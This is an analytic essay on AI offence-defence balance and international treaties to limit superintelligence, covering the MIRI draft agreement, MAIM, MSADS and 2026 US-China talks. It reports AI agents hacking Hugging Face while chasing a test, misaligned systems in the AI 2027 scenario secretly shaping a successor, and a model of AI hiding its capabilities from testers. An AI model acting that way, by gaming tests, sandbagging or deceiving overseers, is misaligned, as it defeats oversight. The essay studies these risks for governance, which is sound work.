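When Byrnes wrote in 2022, AI systems could do little hacking by themselves. The break-in at Hugging Face four years later made his concern about out-of-control AI much more concrete, although the AI agents responsible were trying to pass a test. The attack also came from inside a leading company, so a defence aimed only at criminals and foreign states would not have covered its source. But defenders also have better tools than they did in 2022, because the same hacking skills can be used to find weaknesses before attackers do.

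### What a head start is worth

The balance could shift furthest towards defence in software. Developers can look for weaknesses in a program before attackers have seen it, and a fix can reach millions of computers overnight. Buterin, who is more optimistic than many security experts, therefore expects the "endgame" of cybersecurity to favour defence strongly. He concedes that an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug finder would find plenty of bugs at first. He also expects mistakes to remain where people's intentions are hard to specify and in programs whose security doesn't matter much, but not in the systems that keep people alive.

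Much depends on whether defenders or attackers first get AI that can find bugs. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by about four months. If defenders can use the best closed models during that time, they can fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally good open model. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak are attempts to give defenders this head start.

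Let L be the length of the head start and H the time that defenders need to fix half of the remaining weaknesses. The fraction left at the end is

2^(−L/H).

With a head start of four months, 6 percent of the weaknesses are left if H is one month and 40 percent if H is three months. Suppose there were initially 1,000 weaknesses, and an attacker has a 1 percent chance of finding and using each one that is left. The faster defenders leave about 63, which gives the attacker a 47 percent chance of getting in somewhere. The slower defenders leave about 397, which raises the chance to 98 percent. Fixing 94 percent of the weaknesses is therefore not very reassuring if one break-in is enough to cause a catastrophe. Defenders do much better if an attacker has to break through several separate systems.

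New software also brings new weaknesses. Suppose there are 1,000 weaknesses, and each month defenders fix half of them and developers then add another 100. The total falls to 600, 400, 300 and then 250 after four months, four times as many as if developers had added none. It would never fall below 200. Buterin therefore wants developers to check programs before releasing them, to stop new weaknesses from being added and not just repair them faster.

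The real head start may be shorter than four months. It begins only when defenders get access to a model, and it ends early if someone steals that model. Owners also need time to install a fix after they receive it. Defenders get no head start against a company's own unreleased agents. Better models might also find old weaknesses that earlier ones missed, in which case each new generation would restart the race between attackers and defenders.

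Biology probably favours attackers more. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* rates it as strongly favouring offence at present, but calls its ratings speculative. Buterin estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate testing and quarantine threefold, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of

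4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

If each infected person would otherwise infect 15 others, they would now infect about 0.8, and the outbreak would die out. But if the tests missed a new virus, transmission would fall only by a factor of 6, to 2.5 others per person, and the disease would spread. Buterin therefore also wants sensors that can recognise unknown viruses. People would have to manufacture all this equipment and install it in millions of buildings, which takes much longer than sending out a software update. His calculation does not cover mirror life.

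### Who gets the tools first

A program that finds weaknesses for defenders can also find them for attackers, so Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026. This is a sensible way to preserve the defenders' head start, but it lets a few companies decide who can use some of the strongest defensive tools. For a time, anyone given access could also use these tools to attack people without it.

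Wider access would let more people fix their own systems, but it would also make a leak more likely. If each organisation has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking or misusing a tool, the risk of at least one incident is about 10 percent with ten organisations and about 40 percent with 50. The companies can reduce this conflict by sharing the fixes more widely than the tools. If the maintainers of a popular program get early access, everyone who uses the program benefits from their fixes. However, attackers can study a published fix to find the original flaw, so people who are slow to update may be in more danger than before.

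States may want to keep the best tools for themselves. A government could reasonably argue that private companies should not control what amounts to a weapon, but an army that learned of a weakness might then exploit it in secret instead of having it fixed. Buterin considers militaries and the companies close to them the main source of risk from superintelligent AI, and expects them to seek exemptions from any rules. Bengio warns that if one democracy controlled the most advanced AI and then stopped being a democracy, all of humanity could be in danger. His network of labs would make this less likely, because if a government took over one lab, the others could resist it. The network might still exclude most of the world, since only democracies would belong.

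Liability law could encourage defence without putting anyone in charge of it. In *d/acc*, Buterin suggests making equipment owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A company with a poorly secured data centre would then have a reason to secure it. Nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts, but the threat of liability might still prevent the smaller failures that make such a catastrophe possible.

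### Protection that people control

Passive protection and active response perform very differently on the five tests of a guarantor. A filter or a secure program cannot seize power, so it easily passes the test of restraint. It is also already in place when an attack comes, and attackers can see that it works. But it protects only against the attacks it was built for. An active defender can adapt to new attacks if it is nearly as capable as the attacker, but it may be too slow if it needs approval and dangerous to people if it doesn't. Attackers also have to guess whether the people in charge will order it to respond.

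The motive behind both is unusually dependable, because people would be defending themselves. Belgium had to hope that Britain would still care about its independence if it was attacked. People who run their own defences don't have to rely on someone else's concern for them, although they may neglect those defences during a long peace.

Humans keep final control of force only while the defensive AI systems obey them and they understand enough to give sensible orders. If one company or general commands these systems, that commander could abuse them without anyone else's consent, and voters could remove the commander only if the systems obeyed the law over the commander's orders. Abuse would be harder if several independent labs or agencies commanded the systems, unless they all relied on copies of one model.

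Switching off a defensive AI becomes risky once hospitals, banks and power stations depend on it, and the risk grows as their staff forget how to manage without it. To keep shutdown a realistic option, people would have to maintain backup systems that work without the AI and practise using them, much as pilots still train to land without the autopilot.

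## Treaties and their enforcement

Defensive AI has to cope with powerful systems after someone has built them, but a treaty could stop anyone from building them. People would then keep their leverage over AI, and the treaty would mainly have to restrain governments and companies. That is hard, but states have done similar things before. Someone would also have to be able to punish those who break the treaty.

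### Who could punish a breach?

People use the word "treaty" for three different arrangements. The most familiar is an agreement among states to limit AI. If one state breaks it, the others can cut off trade, withhold chips or use force. This works as long as the state that broke the agreement has not already built an AI that makes it stronger than all of them.

Humans could also make an agreement with AI systems, for example that people will always keep a certain share of the world's resources. Humans can punish a breach while they can still switch the systems off or withhold something the systems need. After that, only other AI systems could punish one. Legal rights for AI might give a system more to lose from a breach, but a court can't enforce a judgment against a party stronger than the police.

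Finally, states could leave enforcement to an AI built for the purpose. In one ending of the *AI 2027* scenario, the United States and China stop their arms race by agreeing to replace their AI systems with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which the existing systems design. Both countries gradually swap their chips for new ones that reveal tampering and run only Consensus-1, so neither can secretly keep its old AI. The leaders think Consensus-1 will serve both their peoples, but both older systems are misaligned and design it to pursue a compromise between their own goals. Nobody can punish Consensus-1 because it runs on all the chips.

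This is fiction, but the weakness it describes is real. Tamper-proof chips could let each government verify which AI the other was running, but they wouldn't reveal that AI's goals. Two rivals could solve the problem of trusting each other and still hand power to a bad ruler. An AI enforcer of this kind has all the risks of a single dominant AI, or singleton, even though people consented to creating it.

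### When cheating pays

Let G be what a party gains by cheating, q the chance that others detect it, and P the penalty they then impose. If the cheat keeps its gain even when caught, it will comply only if

qP ≥ G.

If a party would gain 10 by breaking a treaty and has a 50 percent chance of being detected, the penalty has to be at least 20 to deter it. If the other parties can also take the gain away, as a guarantor does when it defeats an attacker, a penalty of 10 is enough.

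Now suppose the gain is lasting dominance, worth 1,000. At the same rate of detection, if the cheat keeps its gain even when caught, the penalty would have to be 2,000 to deter it. Other states may be unable to impose a penalty anywhere near that large. If the most they can impose is 100, even certain detection will not deter the cheat, and once it is dominant they can't impose any penalty.

They can still deter it if detection comes early enough for them to stop the project. The condition is then

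(1 − q) × 1,000 ≤ q × 100,

so q has to be at least 0.91. A treaty against superintelligence therefore needs members that will almost certainly find a secret project in time and are able to shut it down. A fine or a trade embargo is of little use unless it has that effect.

Another approach is to make cheating less attractive. A superintelligence might kill its own makers, and a leader who believes this has less to gain from building one. If the leader puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent, cheating makes sense only if extinction seems less than nine times as bad as dominance seems good. Most people would probably not cheat on those terms. But a leader who trusts the country's engineers may put the chance at 1 percent, and then cheating makes sense as long as extinction seems less than 99 times as bad. Even leaders who would prefer that nobody built a superintelligence may build one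 because they expect a rival to do so.

### Three proposals

The most detailed proposal for a treaty among states comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. The proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains draft articles for a halt that could last decades. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which could operate even without a signed agreement. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), proposed in 2026, combines MAIM with an international body that would hold most of the world's advanced computing power.

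| | MIRI draft | MAIM | MSADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Caps on training, on unmonitored chips and on some research | No bid for dominance through AI | No frontier research outside the body's own sites |
| Monitoring | Chip tracking, inspectors, spies and whistleblowers | Mostly spies | Constant monitoring of a few large sites |
| Decision rule | The United States and China must agree | Each state decides for itself | An international executive decides, but a minority of states can order a halt |
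| Sanction | Embargoes, then disruption of the project | Sabotage, from cyber-attacks to strikes on data centres | Loss of access to AI, remote shutdown, then military strikes |

### The MIRI draft

The MIRI draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, and any further training of an existing model that takes more than 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the draft's limit.

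The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Together they can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Someone who stayed just within this limit and ran the chips at half that speed would need about four years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations.

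Better algorithms would weaken both limits. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling threefold a year, a task that now takes 10²⁴ operations will take about 3.7 × 10²² after three years, and the same 16 chips could do it in under two months. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computation. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea.

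A government could use the same powers to oppress people, since it would track researchers and know where every large group of chips was. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence built by a company might leave one to ten people in control. They suggest narrow legal powers, openness and control by several countries as safeguards. Their reply is good if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, people would have accepted the surveillance much earlier than they needed to.

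Enforcement also depends on how quickly a country could cheat. The draft lets countries keep their chips, so a government that expelled the inspectors could start training at once. If it needed six months and an embargo took two years to hurt, the embargo would work too late to stop it. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give other countries perhaps a decade to respond. Scher and colleagues left the chips in place so that people could keep using existing AI, and they rely on other states to be willing to intervene quickly.

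### What inspectors can check

Inspectors could most easily check where new chips go. Advanced AI chips are expensive and specialised, and most come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC. If TSMC and its customers cooperated, inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a data centre.

Chips that companies already own are harder to account for. Scher and colleagues would look for them using purchase records, electricity use, intelligence and surprise inspections. They argue that the number of hidden chips matters more than their share of the total. If a country owned five million H100s and declared 99 percent of them, the other 50,000, running at half speed, could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 11 hours.

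Once inspectors have found the chips, they would still need to work out what the chips are doing, starting with whether they are training a new model or running an old one. At present, inspectors would probably need continuous physical access to tell reliably. Chips might eventually report on their own use, but that technology is at an early stage, and owners could refuse to install the necessary software. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. Limits on training would not stop them from making an existing model more capable by letting it work longer on each question.

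Research leaves the least evidence. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and encourage whistleblowers. The record of earlier treaties is not very encouraging. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned the programme's true size only after some of its staff defected.

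Inspectors could probably detect a project that needed a large new data centre, as long as they started before too many chips were in unknown places. They would be much less likely to detect a better algorithm on a small hidden cluster. A detection rate of 91 percent looks possible for the first kind of cheating and very optimistic for the second. Scher and colleagues add that if anyone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, a treaty must also control how people run it. Their draft does not yet do this, and the restrictions Anthropic and OpenAI put on their strongest models in 2026 suggest it may soon have to.

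### Sabotage as the sanction

MAIM is based on attacks that states could already carry out. If a government saw that a rival was about to gain dominance through AI, it would have a strong reason to sabotage the project, perhaps by corrupting the training run or cutting the power supply. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from seeking dominance. Sabotage also removes the gain from cheating, which an embargo may not. *Superintelligence Strategy* says it does not recommend such attacks, and compares itself to work that analysed nuclear deterrence without recommending nuclear war.

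Deterrence requires a line that rivals can recognise and a threat they believe, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks whether either would exist. States would have to agree on an observable activity as the line, and leaders would have to be willing to act when they saw it crossed. Security at the leading AI projects would also have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for a rival state to watch the project and sabotage it. Sabotage might have to succeed repeatedly. If each act delays a project by six months and works 80 percent of the time, the chance that five in a row succeed and hold it back for two and a half years is only 33 percent (0.8⁵).

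*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the key people already believe in it, and that, as with nuclear weapons, there may always be someone who does not. It also predicts that the arrangement will be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will make projects smaller. To police their rivals, states would need strong AI that favoured their own side, which might make the AI more inclined to seek power.

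But *Against racing to AGI* doesn't conclude that states should give up on deterrence. An open race could also end in war, and any delay leaves more time for safety research. I think MAIM is better understood as a way to enforce an agreement than as a substitute for one. A government that has agreed to a numerical limit, such as 10²⁴ operations, at least knows what will provoke an attack, rather than having to guess from a warning about "dominance".

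### One body for most of the chips

MSADS would make checking easier by moving most advanced chips into a few remote, heavily guarded sites. An international organisation would run the sites, train the most capable models there and monitor everything those models did. The organisation would start with a strong executive, modelled on the body that ran the European Coal and Steel Community in the 1950s. Members would get access to the models for approved purposes and share the technologies the models developed.

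The organisation could punish a member by cutting off its access to the best models, and later to computing power in general. Member states could also act against the organisation. About 30 percent of them, voting together, could switch the chips off remotely. As a last resort, a single state with suitable weapons could bomb a site. The sites would be far from cities to limit deaths.

The low voting threshold makes a halt much easier to obtain. Suppose any three of ten members can order a halt, and each is willing to order a necessary one half the time, independently of the others. At least three will agree in about 95 percent of cases, while two powers that both had to agree would do so in only 25 percent. Needless halts would still be rare. If each member has a 5 percent chance of wanting one in a given year, at least three will want one in about 1 percent of years. But allies tend to vote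 together, so a bloc of three could threaten to switch off everyone's AI to get its way on something else.

Critics of such plans worry most about the power of the organisation itself. According to the proposal, power will concentrate anyway if states race, and under MSADS at least two sets of institutions could stop an abuse. The plan would also be difficult to start, because European states would put pressure on reluctant countries by announcing in advance what might lead them to intervene. A country that already feared its rivals might take this as a threat of war. Defenders answer that a race towards dominance would create the same danger with less warning.

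### Terms fixed too late

A treaty with AI systems also has the timing problem that Ukraine's Budapest bargain illustrated, because terms set later reflect how strong the AI is by then. In Mohseni's Proposition 5, humans choose after a first period either to halt AI development and keep what they have, or to let it continue and bargain again.

Suppose AI has made the resources humans hold five times as productive as before, and humans hold 30 percent of all resources. In Mohseni's formula, their payoff is 1 − e^(−5 × 0.3), or 0.78. In the second period resources are 20 times as productive as before AI, so humans would need only 7.5 percent to do equally well. But the AI now depends much less on people and will concede only 5 percent. That lowers the human payoff to 0.63, so humans who foresee it will halt.

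The halt is also bad for the AI. If its output per unit of resources would have risen from 10 to 100, it could have left humans 10 percent, raising their payoff to 0.86, and still increased its own output from 7 to 90. Mohseni proves that if the AI can bind itself in the first period to a later share, humans halt only when no later share would have been better for both sides. He also shows that if humans would halt at one level of AI independence and bargaining power, they would halt at any higher level.

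Humans get good terms in this model because they can credibly threaten to halt AI. Mohseni treats humans as one party, but in practice no single country can halt AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They estimate that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years unless they enforced it on everyone else. So a treaty between humans and AI probably depends on a treaty among states. Without one, an AI could reasonably expect somebody to let it continue no matter what terms it offered.

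### A reason to hide

Many people would like a treaty that halts AI only when it becomes dangerously capable. But such a rule gives a capable AI a reason to deceive its testers, just as a would-be guarantor might. In Mohseni's Proposition 6, continuing is worth V to the AI, pretending to be weaker costs it c, and testers notice the pretence with probability η. The AI hides its ability if

c < (1 − η)V.

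If continuing is worth 50 and pretending costs 1, testers have to catch at least 98 percent of attempts to make hiding pointless.

The result also requires that highly capable AI systems are not too common. Suppose that letting a weak system continue is worth 1 to humans, letting a strong one continue is worth −4, and halting either is worth 0. If every strong system hides its strength, people can't tell strong systems from weak ones. When 10 percent are strong, letting a system continue is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 on average, so people let them all continue, and hiding succeeds. When 30 percent are strong, the average is −0.5, so people halt them all, and strong systems gain nothing by hiding.

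Both well-meaning and hostile systems hide their strength, so a system is not necessarily misaligned because it hides its strength or safe because it looks weak. Mohseni advises against any rule that makes a halt depend only on capability.

The MIRI draft partly avoids the problem because it regulates AIs by the number of operations used to train them, which an AI cannot disguise. Scher and colleagues chose that measure for a different reason, which is that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. But their technical body could also pause a run whose results looked worrying, which would again give the model a reason to hide its ability. A treaty could weaken that reason by treating capable systems less harshly when they are open about their ability. In the example above, if testers catch 60 percent of attempts, hiding is worth 0.4 × 50 − 1 = 19 to the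 AI. If an openly capable AI could continue under restrictions that left it with an outcome worth at least 19 to it, it would have no reason to hide.

### What governments and companies have agreed

Nothing governments or companies had agreed to by late 2026 comes close to these proposals. On 25 September the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for telling each other about serious incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no start date for the channel, and that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would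 have to disclose.

Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that for the channel to work, both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then need a common threshold for notifying each other of incidents, and technical staff to run the channel. Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country might be one trigger. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

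Before the next round, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes a more general account from the Chinese news agency, in which Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump and Xi were due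 to meet again in Miami in December.

A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would be valuable, because soldiers and officers can refuse an order, but it would be very hard to check. From outside, an officer who thinks carefully about a strike looks the same as one who approves whatever the AI recommends. In the compliance condition, q is therefore close to zero, so no realistic penalty would make the promise reliable.

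The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, covers the companies' internal controls and provides for an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it morally binding. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, which could matter if it needs government contracts, but that risk depends on the president.

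Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate how fast they advanced, and governments would then cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match it. Evaluators inside a company should detect a breach more easily than outsiders who see only the finished model. But they could only report the breach, and someone else would have to penalize it. An agreement between rivals to slow down might also conflict with competition law unless governments approved it.

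Only the European Union has an enforcer with legal powers. Its AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, order its provider to withdraw it from the European market, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

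For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that is a fine of €1.5 billion. If breaches have a 50 percent chance of being detected, the fine deters those worth up to €750 million. This may be enough to get a company to publish an honest safety report. It would not deter a company that expected to dominate the world economy, although losing the European market would cost it more than the fine. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes, and the Commission has little power over a model that an American or Chinese laboratory keeps for its own use.

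### The price of an enforcer

The MIRI draft gives final authority to an Executive Council that would begin with only the United States and China, which together have about a fifth of the world's people. The two could change the limits for everyone, and countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects existing power and that fewer members can decide faster, and they expect to add other influential states. Those are fair points, since no agreement would work without the United States and China.

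But rules made by two strong parties tend to suit them. The draft allows exceptions above the ceiling for work that its technical body considers safe, unless a Council member vetoes them. If the United States and China both wanted an exception, nobody else could prevent it. They might then keep each other from cheating while sharing an advantage over everyone else, much as Poland's neighbours kept the peace with one another at Poland's expense. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a milder example. It allowed five states to keep their nuclear weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament, and all five still have them more than fifty years later.

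The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how much enforcement can achieve. It has 191 members and probably kept many countries from building a bomb. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built bombs, and North Korea left and built one too. This is a fairly good record for nuclear weapons, though a single such exception would defeat a treaty against superintelligence.

Another weakness of the Council's veto is that the United States or China could apparently use it to block a surprise inspection of its own sites, because the draft requires the Council to approve these inspections by consensus. The guarantee of Luxembourg had a similar flaw. The draft partly makes up for the veto by letting each country keep watching the other with satellites and spies, and gather evidence without waiting for the Council.

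The organisation in MSADS would give more states a say, but it would also control more. If it held 90 percent of advanced computing power, it would have nine times as much as everyone else combined. MSADS would restrict what the organisation could do with its AI and enforce those restrictions with remote switches and, as a last resort, bombs. The switches would work only if the organisation's own AI could not disable them. Only a few states could bomb a well-defended site, and they are the same powers that dominate the world now. MAIM creates no such organisation, but it leaves every decision to the governments capable of sabotage, so people elsewhere would have no vote.

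### How treaties do on the tests

Today states are easily strong enough to enforce limits on AI, because data centres are large, fixed buildings that need a great deal of electricity. States will stay strong enough only while the treaty holds, because if a secret project succeeds, the other members may no longer be able to punish it.

States have a better motive than most guarantors. Britain had a reason to defend Belgium apart from the treaty, because it had an interest in the coast opposite its own. Every state would have a similar reason to stop a superintelligence that threatened its own people. But each state also has a reason to cheat, because it fears being left behind, and that reason grows stronger the more it suspects others of cheating.

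A government that breaks the treaty may doubt that anyone would bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons. The threat of enforcement is more believable if it starts with small steps, such as shutting down one cluster remotely, which governments can take without risking a war. Whether members act in time depends mostly on how many chips the violator already has. Members have years to respond if the country must first build chip factories, but may have only weeks if it already has a million chips in a monitored data centre.

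Treaties do worst on restraint because they would limit how states treat one another but leave each government free to use permitted AI against its own citizens. Today's models could already help a dictator watch a population, and none of the three proposals would guarantee anyone a vote. So a treaty could protect people from a superintelligence without giving them full human standing.

The American and Chinese governments would have the final power to use force under the MIRI draft. American voters can remove their government, but Chinese citizens can't vote theirs out, and people in other countries can't remove either one. Under MAIM, the final power would belong to any state able to carry out sabotage, and under MSADS, to the international organisation and the strongest member states. An abuse would require the consent of two governments under the MIRI draft. Under MSADS, it would require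 the organisation's executive to take part and more than 70 percent of the members to do nothing. Under MAIM, a single government could decide to sabotage a harmless project.

Treaties are easier to end than rule by an AI, since human governments make them and can leave them. That protects people from being locked into one arrangement, but a new president could also abandon the agreement quickly. If the treaty lets people remove governments that abuse it, it also needs a way to keep the limits on AI in place when new governments take over.
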